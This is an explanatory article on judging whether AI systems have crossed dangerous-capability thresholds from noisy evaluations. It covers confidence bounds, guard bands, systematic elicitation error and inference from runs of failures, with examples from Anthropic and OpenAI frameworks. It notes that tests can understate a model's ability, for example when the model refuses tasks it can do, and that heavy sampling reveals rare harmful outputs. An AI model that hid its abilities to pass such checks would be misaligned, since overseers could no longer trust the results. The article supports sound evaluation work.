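# Using Noisy Evaluations to Decide Whether an AI System Has Crossed a Capability Threshold

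## What a capability threshold claim says, and how it can be wrong

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI developer or regulator requires a different response to an AI system: tighter security, limits on who may use it, or a halt to its development. Companies that build the most capable models publish such thresholds, mostly for abilities that could help someone cause mass casualties or could speed up AI research itself. Before releasing a model, they test it and announce whether it is above or below each threshold. Any such statement about an AI system is a threshold claim.

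Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version paired levels of capability with protections, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic (2026) still describes the policy as voluntary, but GovAI points out that frameworks of this type have since served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. A mistaken claim may therefore now concern a regulator as well as the company that made it.

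### Thresholds in current use

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released with the model in July, defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known types of weapon and use them with potentially catastrophic results. It crosses the CB-2 threshold if it can substitute for the human experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons, so that a well-resourced team could go from design to deployment without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

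Another Anthropic threshold covers AI systems that fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. To judge whether Opus 5 had crossed it, the company asked whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's AI progress, and whether the model was close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. It answered no to both. It also concluded that Opus 5 is below CB-2, but treated the model as if it had CB-1 capabilities.

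OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses two capability levels. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and that Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers three areas, gives the full definitions.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or, connected to equipment, completes the whole production cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention |
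| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and builds working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Acts as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new model generation in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

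A model at High needs security controls and, in biology and cybersecurity, safeguards before release. At Critical, the safeguards must be in place during development, and the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

These definitions change, so a threshold claim needs a date and a version before anyone can check it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and the company's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, lists changes to its thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework in August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

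### A matter of degree and a yes-or-no answer

Ability mostly comes in degrees. A model can help a novice a little or a lot, or with only some stages of a task. A company's response is closer to all-or-nothing, because it either applies the stronger protections or doesn't. The threshold therefore has to divide a continuous range, and the definitions above do this with words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "many". Two people who knew everything about a model could still disagree about whether its help was significant, and no test could settle that disagreement. Anthropic concedes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1.

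Developers apply a written capability threshold by choosing tests and setting a cutoff score on each. OpenAI calls its cutoffs on automated tests "indicative thresholds". It sets them in advance, and a model that reaches them may have reached the capability threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs the scores with OpenAI's other evidence about the model, including how robust the tests are. The group can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for deeper investigation.

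OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a more measurable definition, with shared industry thresholds based on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better) and other evaluations. Perplexity is a number on a continuous scale, so using it makes the threshold much less vague. It also makes the threshold only distantly related to any particular harm, since nobody can tell from a perplexity score what a model could do for a weapons team.

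### Four kinds of claim

The sentence "this model is below the threshold" can stand for at least four different statements, and they need different evidence.

One kind of claim is that a success rate or score lies below a limit. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model designs DNA fragments meant to evade gene-synthesis companies' screening. Anthropic's lowest level of concern begins when the model evades at least one screening method for all 10 target pathogens. Opus 5 did this for 7 of the 10, so it stayed below that level. On two longer virology tasks, Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872, both above the limit of 0.80. This kind of claim compares one measured quantity with one fixed limit, and it is the easiest to handle statistically.

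Other claims compare the model with people. On a virology test with images, experts averaged 0.221 and Opus 5 scored 0.59, so it can't be called below the expert baseline on that test. On a task in designing RNA sequences, Anthropic compared the model's average over eight attempts with two benchmarks from 57 human participants, their 75th percentile and their best score. Opus 5 passed the 75th percentile. These benchmarks are themselves measurements, and a different group of 57 people would have had a different 75th percentile and, very likely, a quite different best score.

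An uplift claim puts a limit on the factor by which access to a model raises people's success or speed at a task. Anthropic's doubling of research pace is an example, and OpenAI's one-fifth of the time amounts to a factor of five. Such a claim compares people's results with the model to what the same people would have achieved on the same work without it. Anthropic counts only acceleration attributable to AI, so any speed-up from extra staff or computing power must be subtracted first.

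The most demanding claim is that the model cannot do the task under any elicitation (the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and effort used to bring out a model's best performance). Saying that a model does not meet OpenAI's Critical definition in cybersecurity, or that it could not substitute for a weapons expert, comes close to this. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to state exactly which system they tested, including the version, settings, tools, and budget of queries or tokens. That is enough for a claim about a success rate, which can be limited to those conditions. A "cannot" claim also covers all the conditions that nobody tried. A single success refutes it, and failures support it only to the extent that the attempts resembled the best a determined user could manage. OpenAI therefore treats any one round of elicitation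 as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use.

Problems arise when evidence for one kind of claim is used to support another. CB-2 is a "cannot" claim, but the automated tests for it produce scores and human comparisons. Anthropic calls good performance on the RNA task "necessary but insufficient" for the ability to design novel biological sequences. If that is right, a model that did badly would probably lack the ability, but a good result wouldn't settle whether a model has it. Opus 5 did well, so Anthropic had to base its conclusion about CB-2 on other evidence, mainly signs that Opus 5 was weaker than a model it had already judged.

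### Two errors and a worked example

A rule-out is a conclusion that the system is below the threshold, and a rule-in is a conclusion that it is above. A wrong rule-out is called a false clearance, and a wrong rule-in is called a false alarm. OpenAI says it wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall". Precision is the share of rule-ins that are correct, so false alarms lower it. Recall is the share of systems above the threshold that the evaluation catches, so false clearances lower it.

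Suppose a developer decides that a system is above the threshold if it completes a certain task in at least 10% of attempts. Testers run 100 independent attempts and count 4 successes. The observed rate is 4%, but the true rate, meaning the rate over an endless series of attempts, could be higher, because chance may have lowered the number of successes in this sample.

A system with a true rate of 8.9% would produce four or fewer successes in about 5% of such tests, and a system with a higher rate would do so less often. So 8.9% is the 95% upper confidence bound. An upper confidence bound is a value computed from the data that falls below the true value in at most a stated share of repetitions, here 5%. Since 8.9% is less than 10%, the testers can rule out a true rate of 10% or more at that standard.

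With one more success they could not. Five successes in 100 give an upper bound of about 10.2%, although the observed rate is only half the limit. For a rule-in the same reasoning runs from the other side, and it takes at least 16 successes. Any count from 5 to 15 leaves the question open. (Some evaluators widen the open region on purpose with a guard band, a strip next to the threshold in which they give no clearance.)

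A system whose true rate is exactly 10% will score four or fewer, and so be falsely cleared, in about 2.4% of tests. If the developer is cautious and treats every open result as if the system were above the threshold, a system with a true rate of 6%, which is safely below it, will set off a false alarm in 72% of tests. A system with a true rate of 3% will still do so in 18%. Moving the cutoff from four successes makes one error less likely and the other more likely, so the choice depends on how harmful each error would be. Running more attempts can make both less likely.

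The 5% left over from a 95% bound is how often the procedure gives a wrong answer over many repetitions. It leaves out whatever the testers knew beforehand, so the bound does not mean there is a 95% probability that the system is below the limit, though people often read it that way. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a particular result should change an opinion. It is how many times more probable the result is if the system is above the threshold than if it is below.

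The system in the earlier example had 4 successes. A system with a true rate of 10% produces exactly 4 in about 1.6% of tests, and one with a true rate of 3% does so in about 17%. The result is therefore about 11 times as likely at 3% as at 10%, a likelihood ratio of roughly 0.09. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now hold odds of about 11 to 1 in favor of "below".

The likelihood ratio depends on which rate below the threshold is used for comparison. Eight successes are about 15 times more probable from a 10% system than from a 3% system, which looks like good evidence of danger. But they are only about 1.1 times more probable from a 10% system than from a 6% system, so they barely distinguish systems that close to the threshold. An evaluator who quotes a likelihood ratio should therefore name the two rates being compared.

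### Errors that more attempts do not reduce

The arithmetic above covers only random error, which arises by chance when the number of attempts is limited. Halving this error takes four times as many attempts.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is only part of what separates a score from an ability. Most evaluators, in their account, work with a model from human testing known as classical test theory, whether or not they realize it. It can be written φ = θ + ε, where φ is the observed score, θ the true score, and ε a random error that averages out to zero. For people this is a tolerable assumption. For AI systems it fails, because their performance also shifts with things that are not random at all. Jo and Wilson therefore add terms:

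φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + ε

Here s(x) is the shift caused by how the tester phrased the question, r(h) is the shift caused by settings such as the sampling temperature (which controls how varied the outputs are), and g(c) is the shift caused by context, such as the standing instructions that precede the question. These errors are systematic, so they recur whenever the tester repeats the attempts under the same conditions. Benchmarks usually include only one phrasing of each question, so s(x) does not average out in standard testing.

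Suppose the system in the invented case has a true success rate of 12% with good instructions, which puts it above the threshold, but the testers' clumsy instructions lower the rate to 4%. In 100 attempts, they will probably see about four successes, which gives an upper confidence bound of 8.9%. If they run 10,000 attempts and 400 succeed, the bound falls to about 4.3%. Their conclusion that the system is below the threshold now looks much better supported, but it is just as wrong, because the bound applies only to the success rate under those instructions.

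Systematic errors can raise or lower a model's score. The score is too low if the model refuses tasks it can do, so Anthropic also runs its weapons-related tests on a "helpful-only" version without the safeguards. The score is too high if test questions leaked into the training data, so Anthropic used unpublished sequences in its novel-biology tasks. Anthropic also reports the highest score among several snapshots of the model taken during training. The highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate what the model can do, so this practice makes false alarms more likely, which is reasonable when false clearance is the greater worry.

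### "We did not see it" and "it is not there"

Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 does not cross its research threshold, and the first reason it gives is that "we do not observe" a sustained doubling of pace caused by AI. This reason describes what Anthropic's measurements showed, so the conclusion also requires assuming that the measurements would probably have shown a doubling if one had happened.

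The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a clean test result supports the claim that a system lacks a capability. If a test detects a capable system 95% of the time and has no false positives, a clean result is 20 times more probable from an incapable system than from a capable one, which is strong evidence of absence. If a test that also has no false positives detects a capable system only half the time, a clean result favors absence by just 2 to 1, which is weak grounds for releasing a model. In both cases, the testers would report that they found no sign of the capability.

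Developers have also begun to state openly when they can neither rule a capability in nor rule it out. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra, a model then in development. Preliminary results and expert assessments were strong enough that OpenAI could no longer clear the model, but it had not yet established that Astra met the definition of Critical. It tightened its security controls anyway and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

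## When a rough measurement can settle a yes-or-no question

Suppose someone estimates the number of identical coins in a sealed bag by weighing it, and the estimate is never off by more than 0.4 of a coin. If the estimate is 7.3, the true number lies between 6.9 and 7.7, so it must be 7, the only whole number in that range. This fairly crude measurement is enough to determine the exact count because any two possible answers are at least one coin apart. If the error could be as large as 0.5, it would not always be enough, since an estimate of 7.5 would fit both 7 and 8.

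A system's true success rate can lie anywhere between 0 and 100%, including very close to a threshold. The distance between the true rate and the threshold is the margin, and a measurement puts the system on the correct side whenever its total error is smaller than the margin. If the threshold is 50% and the true rate is 30%, a measurement that may be wrong by up to 15 percentage points will show between 15% and 45%, which is always on the correct side. If the true rate is 48%, an error of 3 points can put the reading on the wrong side.

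Testers see only the reading, so they can be sure which side of the threshold the true rate is on only if the reading is further from the threshold than the largest possible error. With an error of up to 15 points, a reading of 45% could come from any true rate between 30% and 60%, so it can't show whether the system has crossed a threshold in that range. To guarantee a conclusive reading, the true rate must be more than 30 points from the threshold, twice the largest error, because the error can move the reading 15 points closer and the reading must still be more than 15 points away.

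No finite precision can settle the question when the value lies exactly on the threshold. Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, give the example of a measured value that falls exactly on 1/2, the end-point of an interval. A reading of 0.50 also fits a value slightly below 1/2, as does 0.500 or any reading with more digits.

### How many attempts a given margin needs

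When the measurement is a count of successes, testers can reduce the error due to chance, which is one source of error, by running more attempts. The number they need depends on two requirements. Let p₀ be the threshold and p₁ the system's true success rate, which is below it. In n independent attempts, the observed rate varies around the true rate p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n) and roughly follows a normal curve unless n is small. The testers clear the system if the observed rate is no higher than some cutoff c.

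They want a false clearance in at most 5% of tests. The hardest case is a system exactly at the threshold. Since 5% of a normal curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below its center, the cutoff must be

c = p₀ − 1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

They also want to clear the system in 80% of tests if its true rate is p₁. (Statisticians call this 80% the power of the test.) Since 80% of a normal curve lies below a point 0.842 standard deviations above its center, the cutoff must also be

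c = p₁ + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n)

Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives

n = [ (1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the handbook of the US standards institute, uses the same normal approximation, and the online calculator in Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Test 1 Proportion* uses this one-sided formula. For a threshold of 50%, it gives these numbers:

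| True success rate | Margin | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 points | 37 |
| 40% | 10 points | 153 |
| 45% | 5 points | 617 |
| 48% | 2 points | about 3,860 |
| 49% | 1 point | about 15,500 |
| 49.9% | 0.1 points | about 1.5 million |

The number of attempts is roughly proportional to one over the square of the margin, because the margin is in the denominator of a squared fraction whose numerator hardly changes from row to row. A margin one-tenth as wide therefore needs about a hundred times as many attempts.

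In the test with 37 attempts, the testers clear the system if it succeeds 13 times or fewer. A system whose true success rate is exactly at the 50% threshold is cleared in 4.9% of tests, and a system at 30% in about 80%. A system at 48% is cleared in only about 8%. Opus 5's score of 0.802 was even closer to its limit of 0.80. The normal approximation fails when successes are very rare, so a run with no successes needs a different calculation.

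The same squared term appears in evaluations of AI systems. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) examines language models that judge the safety of other outputs. It gives the number of items needed to detect that a judge changes its verdicts more often than its usual 5% rate of random flips. Detecting an excess of 5 percentage points takes about 185 items, and detecting an excess of 3 points takes 477. The samples had 200 to 500 items per model, which was enough to detect the 5-point excess for every model but the 3-point excess for only one.

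*Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for fairness, shows that a small test can still detect a strong asymmetry. One part compares refusals on matched pairs of prompts, and only the pairs in which the model treats the two prompts differently help measure bias. With 9 such pairs, the test has 80% power only if the split is about 91% to 9%. Detecting a 3-to-1 split with the same power takes about 30 such pairs. The designers increased this part from 30 pairs of prompts to 50, but still describe it as a detector of strong asymmetries. For any group with fewer than 25 pairs, their software reports "insufficient sample" and gives no verdict.

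A test with too small a sample can easily produce a reassuringly small number. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures how much the wording of a prompt changes the verdicts of models used as judges. On one task, 13 of the 20 usable results came from samples too small to detect an effect of the size they reported. *JudgeSense* warns that a small estimate from such a sample "is not evidence of a small effect". Similarly, an observed rate somewhat below a capability threshold does not by itself show that the system's true rate is below it.

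The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but repeated attempts at the same task usually aren't. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which covers audits that put the same query to a language model many times, points out that dependence makes the effective sample smaller than the number of runs. Suppose testers run 10 attempts at each of 10 tasks, and results on the same task have a correlation of 0.3. The usual correction divides the 100 attempts by 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, which gives an effective sample of about 27, fewer than the 37 needed for even the widest margin in the table.

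### Guard bands

Manufacturers and inspectors have written rules for deciding cases near a limit. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), known as JCGM 106 after the joint committee that wrote it, separates the tolerance limit, which applies to an item's true value, from the acceptance limit, which applies to its measured value. The interval between them is called the guard band. The guide is published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), which coordinates national rules on measuring instruments.

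The simplest rule has no guard band, so the two limits coincide. An item whose reading falls almost on the limit then has up to a 50% chance of getting the wrong verdict. Inspectors of measuring instruments have used this rule, but they also require the uncertainty of the inspection to be at most one-third of the largest error the instrument is allowed.

Guarded acceptance moves the acceptance limit inside the tolerance limit, commonly by twice the standard uncertainty (the standard deviation of the measurement error). If the errors follow a normal curve, any accepted item then has at most a 2.3% chance of being outside the tolerance. For a capability threshold of 50% and 100 attempts, the standard uncertainty near the threshold is 5 points, so testers would clear a system as below the threshold only if its observed rate was 40% or less. With 2,500 attempts, the standard uncertainty falls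 to 1 point, and they could clear a system at 48%.

A guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit. OIML describes a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% of the measured speed. If the limit is 100 km/h and the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken it, they should issue tickets only from about 107 km/h. Drivers measured between 100 and 107 km/h are not ticketed, though they may have been speeding. An AI developer that restricts a model only after clear proof that it has crossed a threshold follows the same rule, whereas OpenAI's treatment of Astra was closer to guarded acceptance.

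Metrologists call the chance of accepting an item that fails the specification the consumer's risk, and the chance of rejecting a good item the producer's risk. For a threshold claim, these correspond to false clearance and false alarm. In one of OIML's examples, 90 of every 100 resistors a machine makes meet the specification. An inspection with narrow guard bands rejects 7 of the 90 good resistors and accepts 1 of the 10 bad ones, so the consumer's risk is 1% and the producer's risk is 7%. Widening the guard bands would reduce the consumer's risk and increase the producer's risk.

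AI developers can use the guard band but not the 1% and 7% risk figures. Those figures depend on knowing what the machine usually produces, which the manufacturer learned by measuring a large sample very accurately. An AI developer makes a few models and usually intends each to be more capable than the last, so it has no stable output from which to estimate how many models lie near the threshold.

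### Indifference zones

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) warns that a very small difference can be statistically significant in a large sample. In the earlier table, about 15,500 attempts would usually be enough to show that a system at 49% is below a threshold of 50%, but that system is hardly any safer than one at 50%.

Statisticians deal with this by setting an indifference zone, a range of true values in which they accept either verdict. Suppose the zone runs from 40% up to the threshold of 50%. The testers design the test so that they clear a system at 40% or less at least 80% of the time, and a system at 50% or more at most 5% of the time. That takes about 153 attempts. They set no error limit for a system at 45%, which they would clear about a third of the time.

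Testers use a guard band, which is a range of readings, to avoid clearing a system that has crossed the threshold. An indifference zone is a range of true values below the threshold where they are prepared to fail a system anyway. The width of this zone also determines how many attempts the test needs, so testers can work out before they start whether they have the resources to run it.

Evaluators should decide which differences are too small to matter before they see any results, because afterwards they can choose a cutoff that gives the verdict they want. *JudgeSense* treats differences below 0.02 as having no practical meaning, and states that this cutoff was chosen after the first judge's results were in. That disclosure lets readers give the cutoff less weight.

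### Which claims data can establish

Mathematicians have worked out in general which claims about a probability can be established from random samples. Genin and Kelly call a claim verifiable if, for any error rate testers choose, however small, there is a method that accepts the claim no more often than that rate when the claim is false. When the claim is true, the method's chance of accepting it must also approach 100% as data accumulate.

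Their theorem is that, under mild conditions, the verifiable claims are exactly the "open" ones. A claim is open if, whenever it holds, it would still hold after any small enough change in the true value. "The success rate is strictly below 50%" is open. At 49.9%, for example, the rate would have to rise by 0.1 points to make the claim false. "The success rate is at or above 50%" is not open, because at exactly 50% any decrease makes it false.

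Suppose a test consists of 1,000 attempts, and a method declares "at or above 50%" in 90% of tests when the true rate is exactly 50%. The probability of any result in 1,000 attempts changes smoothly with the true rate, so the method must make the same declaration in almost 90% of tests when the true rate is 49.9999%, even though that rate is below 50%. Running more attempts narrows the range of true rates where this error is likely, but doesn't eliminate it.

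To verify that a system's success rate is strictly below a threshold, testers can require the observed rate to fall below the threshold by a margin, or guard band, that shrinks as attempts accumulate. Genin and Kelly give a formula for the band's width. With a 5% error rate and a 50% threshold, testers can clear a system at an observed rate of about 25% after 100 attempts, 46.7% after 10,000, and 49.6% after a million. Any system whose true rate is strictly below the threshold will eventually be cleared. The band is this wide because it limits the total chance of a false clearance to 5% even if testers check the result after every attempt.

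Which claim is verifiable depends on how the developer words the threshold. If "above" means a success rate of at least 50%, data can verify that a system is below the threshold but can only refute the claim that it is above. If "above" means more than 50%, the reverse is true. The two wordings differ only for a system with a success rate of exactly 50%, which a real system would almost never have. In practice, systems near the threshold matter more, because the number of attempts needed grows without limit as the success rate gets closer to 50%. Testers therefore cannot promise in advance that a certain sample size will settle the question for every system.

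Dembo and Peres (1994), in *A Topological Criterion for Hypothesis Testing*, set a weaker standard by asking when there is a sequence of tests that almost surely makes only finitely many errors. Devroye and Lugosi (2002) describe such a rule as making "the right decision eventually". By this standard, data can distinguish "strictly below 50%" from "at or above 50%", even for a system exactly on the threshold. Testers could answer "at or above" by default and switch to "below" whenever the observed rate falls under the shrinking band. But they would never know whether they had already made their last error, so the guarantee is little help to someone who must decide this month whether to release a model.

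*Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements* (Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues, 2026) extends these results to instruments that report only a limited number of digits. Its tests can return a third verdict, to suspend judgment. The paper compares several questions about a biased coin. Three of them, adapted to a capability threshold of 50%, show how much a gap between the alternatives helps.

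| Alternatives | What a test can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Strictly below 50%, or at or above it | A limit on false clearances, but no such limit on false alarms |
| Strictly below or strictly above 50%, with exactly 50% known to be impossible | Limits on both errors if the test may suspend judgment, but no sample size that is enough for every system |
| Below 45% or above 55%, with nothing in between | Limits on both errors at a sample size fixed in advance, using an instrument of fixed precision |

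The coins in the bag are like the last row because nothing lies between 7 and 8. An indifference zone is a similar gap, but one set by definition, so real systems may still fall inside it.

Boeken and colleagues also consider tests that must return a yes or no. If there is a real gap between the two alternatives, undecided cases can go to either side. If the alternatives are "strictly below" and "at or above", undecided cases must count as "at or above" to keep the limit on false clearances. If they are "strictly below" and "strictly above", no two-verdict test keeps both error limits. A developer that can only announce "crossed" or "not crossed" must therefore give up one of these limits near the threshold.

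### When experts disagree about the threshold

So far the threshold has been an exact number. OIML's rules require an item to have a stated limit and a single measurable property, defined precisely enough to have "an essentially unique true value". Written capability thresholds seldom meet this condition because they use words like "significantly" and "meaningful". AI evaluators in medicine have a similar problem because, according to the healthcare primer, researchers are still determining acceptable thresholds for many metrics.

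Suppose experts agree on the task but place the threshold anywhere between 40% and 60%. They will all agree that a system is below the threshold only if its true rate is below 40%, and that it is above the threshold only if its rate is above 60%. To rule out a crossing, testers must therefore measure the margin from 40%. A system at 30% now has a margin of 10 points instead of 20, and the formula gives 142 attempts instead of 37. For a system at 48%, no number of attempts will help, because the experts would disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold even if they knew its exact rate.

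Whichever verdict the testers reach in this range, some of the experts will think it is wrong. This differs from an indifference zone, where the testers have agreed that either verdict is acceptable. The experts can narrow the range by discussing concrete cases and writing down a number before the test. If they can't agree on one, using their lowest number guards against false clearance but makes false alarms more likely.

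Some thresholds are uncertain because they depend on a human baseline, which has sampling error. Testers must add this error to the error in the model's score. They can reduce the baseline's error by recruiting more participants, but more data won't settle what a word like "significantly" means in a threshold's definition.

### Systematic error sets a minimum margin

More attempts also don't reduce systematic errors, such as those caused by clumsy instructions. If these errors could hide up to b points of ability, testers who want to rule out the capability have to subtract b from the margin before calculating how many attempts they need. Zarathu gives a formula of this form for clinical studies in which a difference counts only if it exceeds a set amount. The formula subtracts that amount from the distance in the denominator, so the required sample grows without limit as the remainder approaches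 zero.

If a system succeeds in 30% of attempts under test conditions and the threshold is exactly 50%, the margin is 20 points. If the test might understate the system's ability by 10 points, the testers must show that the measured rate is below 40%, which takes 142 attempts. If it might understate it by 18 points, they need about 3,300. At 20 points, no margin is left, and even a million attempts would not justify clearing the system. Testers can therefore rule out a crossing only if the margin is larger than b, the allowance for hidden ability. Disagreement about the threshold also reduces the margin. If some experts put the threshold as low as 40%, an allowance of 10 points again leaves no margin.

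The rules for guard bands do not solve this problem, because OIML assumes that someone has already corrected for every significant systematic effect they recognized. In its example, a laboratory that tests animals for a banned steroid adds the substance to ten clean samples at a concentration close to the legal threshold, measures them, and concludes that its method has no significant systematic error. The nearest equivalent for an AI evaluation is a positive control, a model known to have the capability, but a suitable one may not exist for the most dangerous capabilities.

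Without such a check, testers can try several sets of instructions and see how far the score moves. That gives only a minimum for b, since untried instructions might move the score further. The estimate of b is then partly a judgment, which matters more when the margin is small. A system that succeeds in 2% of attempts stays below a threshold of 50% even if the test understates its ability by 40 points. For the system at 30%, an understatement of 20 points is enough to change the verdict.

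## Inferring absence from a run of failures

In tests for the most dangerous capabilities, a system may fail every attempt. A normal curve is no use for such a result, but the exact calculation is simple. If the true success rate is p, each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which a run of n failures would have only a 5% chance of happening:

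(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 520 failures in a row, testers can rule out success rates above 0.57%, or about one success in 174 attempts, with 95% confidence. The failures don't show whether the true rate is 0.3%, 0.001% or zero.

Doctors use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts p at about 3/n. Taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right-hand side is very close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reading reports of zero complications in more than 30 patients. For 520 attempts, the rule gives 0.58%. With few attempts, its estimate is much too high. For a case in Khurdi (2026), *No Task Fails Every Time*, with zero events in five observations, the rule gives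 60% and the exact formula gives 45.1%.

### From one attempt to many

A user who makes many attempts can be likely to succeed even when the success rate per attempt is low. The chance of at least one success in m independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. At a rate of 0.57% per attempt, about 120 attempts give even odds of at least one success, and 500 attempts give a chance of about 94%. No matter how many times testers fail in a row, they can't rule out a rate at which a user making the same number of attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

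Testers who want to show that a user is unlikely to succeed therefore need far more attempts than the user has. To show that someone with 500 attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, they must get the upper bound on the success rate per attempt down to about 1 in 9,750. That takes about 29,200 attempts without a success, or 58 times as many as the user has.

The 94% figure uses the highest rate that the test left open, so it is not a forecast. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that 95% bounds chosen out of caution can backfire when used in further calculations. If an analyst starts by assuming that every rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely, then after 520 failures the chance of at least one success in the next 500 attempts is about 49%. The chance is about 29% under the Jeffreys prior, another standard starting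 assumption, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%. Statisticians regard both assumptions as nearly neutral, so the test result alone doesn't determine the probability.

Language models sometimes have success rates that are very low but not zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaking them. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most probable next word at every step, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For the other four models, the share of requests that produced at least one ranged from 17.9% to 99.5%.

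An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful. With so many answers per request, if the judge wrongly flagged just one safe answer in 10,000, those errors alone would leave 63% of the requests with at least one flagged answer. A user would also have to recognize the useful answer among thousands of others, which is easy for a program they can run but hard for an untested weapon design.

The success rate also varies between prompts. If the 520 attempts used different prompts, the bound of 0.57% applies to the average rate over prompts of that kind. Up to about 1 in 174 of those prompts could still work every time, and a user who found one would need only one attempt.

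Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, take this variation into account. If query i produces the dangerous behavior with probability pᵢ, the chance that at least one of n queries does so is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Much of this risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. To forecast it, the researchers estimate each query's probability, p, in a small test and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

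Forecasts of misuse risk across 90,000 queries, based on 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the actual risk 86% of the time. In a set of tests that forecast the risk of the single riskiest query, 34% of the forecasts were too low. The forecasting method needs a probability for each query, not just a list of failures, and it assumes that real users' queries resemble the test queries. A tenfold error could also easily put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

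### How much a clean result should change an opinion

An upper bound shows which success rates a clean result (one with no successes) rules out. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much such a result should change someone's opinion. Her subject is harmful outputs, but the same mathematics applies to successes at a dangerous task. Her main example has 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

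Kaur compares a model that produces harmful outputs at a rate p with a model that is half as harmful, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean result in n trials is

Λ₀ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

If p is 1%, 520 clean trials give a ratio of 0.073, or about 14 to 1 in favor of the safer model. If p is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, or only 1.3 to 1. Even the more harmful model would then average about half a harmful output in 520 trials, so seeing none would not be surprising.

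The rarer the harm, the more trials a clean result needs to be informative. To double the odds in favor of the safer model takes 138 trials if p is 1%, 1,386 if p is 0.1%, and about 139,000 if p is 1 in 100,000. If testers can run at most N trials, the lowest rate at which a clean result can reach a required likelihood ratio τ is approximately

p_min = ln(1/τ) / (N(1 − r))

Here r is the safer model's rate as a fraction of the other's, so r is 0.5 in Kaur's comparison. How small τ should be depends on how harmful each of the two errors would be. Requiring a clean result to double the odds is a weak standard, and it corresponds to a τ of 0.5. With a limit of 100,000 trials, the boundary is then about 1 in 72,000. Below that rate, a clean result cannot double the odds. Kaur does not claim that any particular weapons-related category lies below this boundary, because nobody has measured the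 rates well enough.

The limit of 100,000 trials is an assumption about what testers can afford. It may be too low for short prompts that a program can grade, since Angell and colleagues drew more than 3 million answers from each small model. It is far too high for tasks that take hours and need expert graders, and if testers can afford only 200 such tasks, the boundary rises to about 0.7%.

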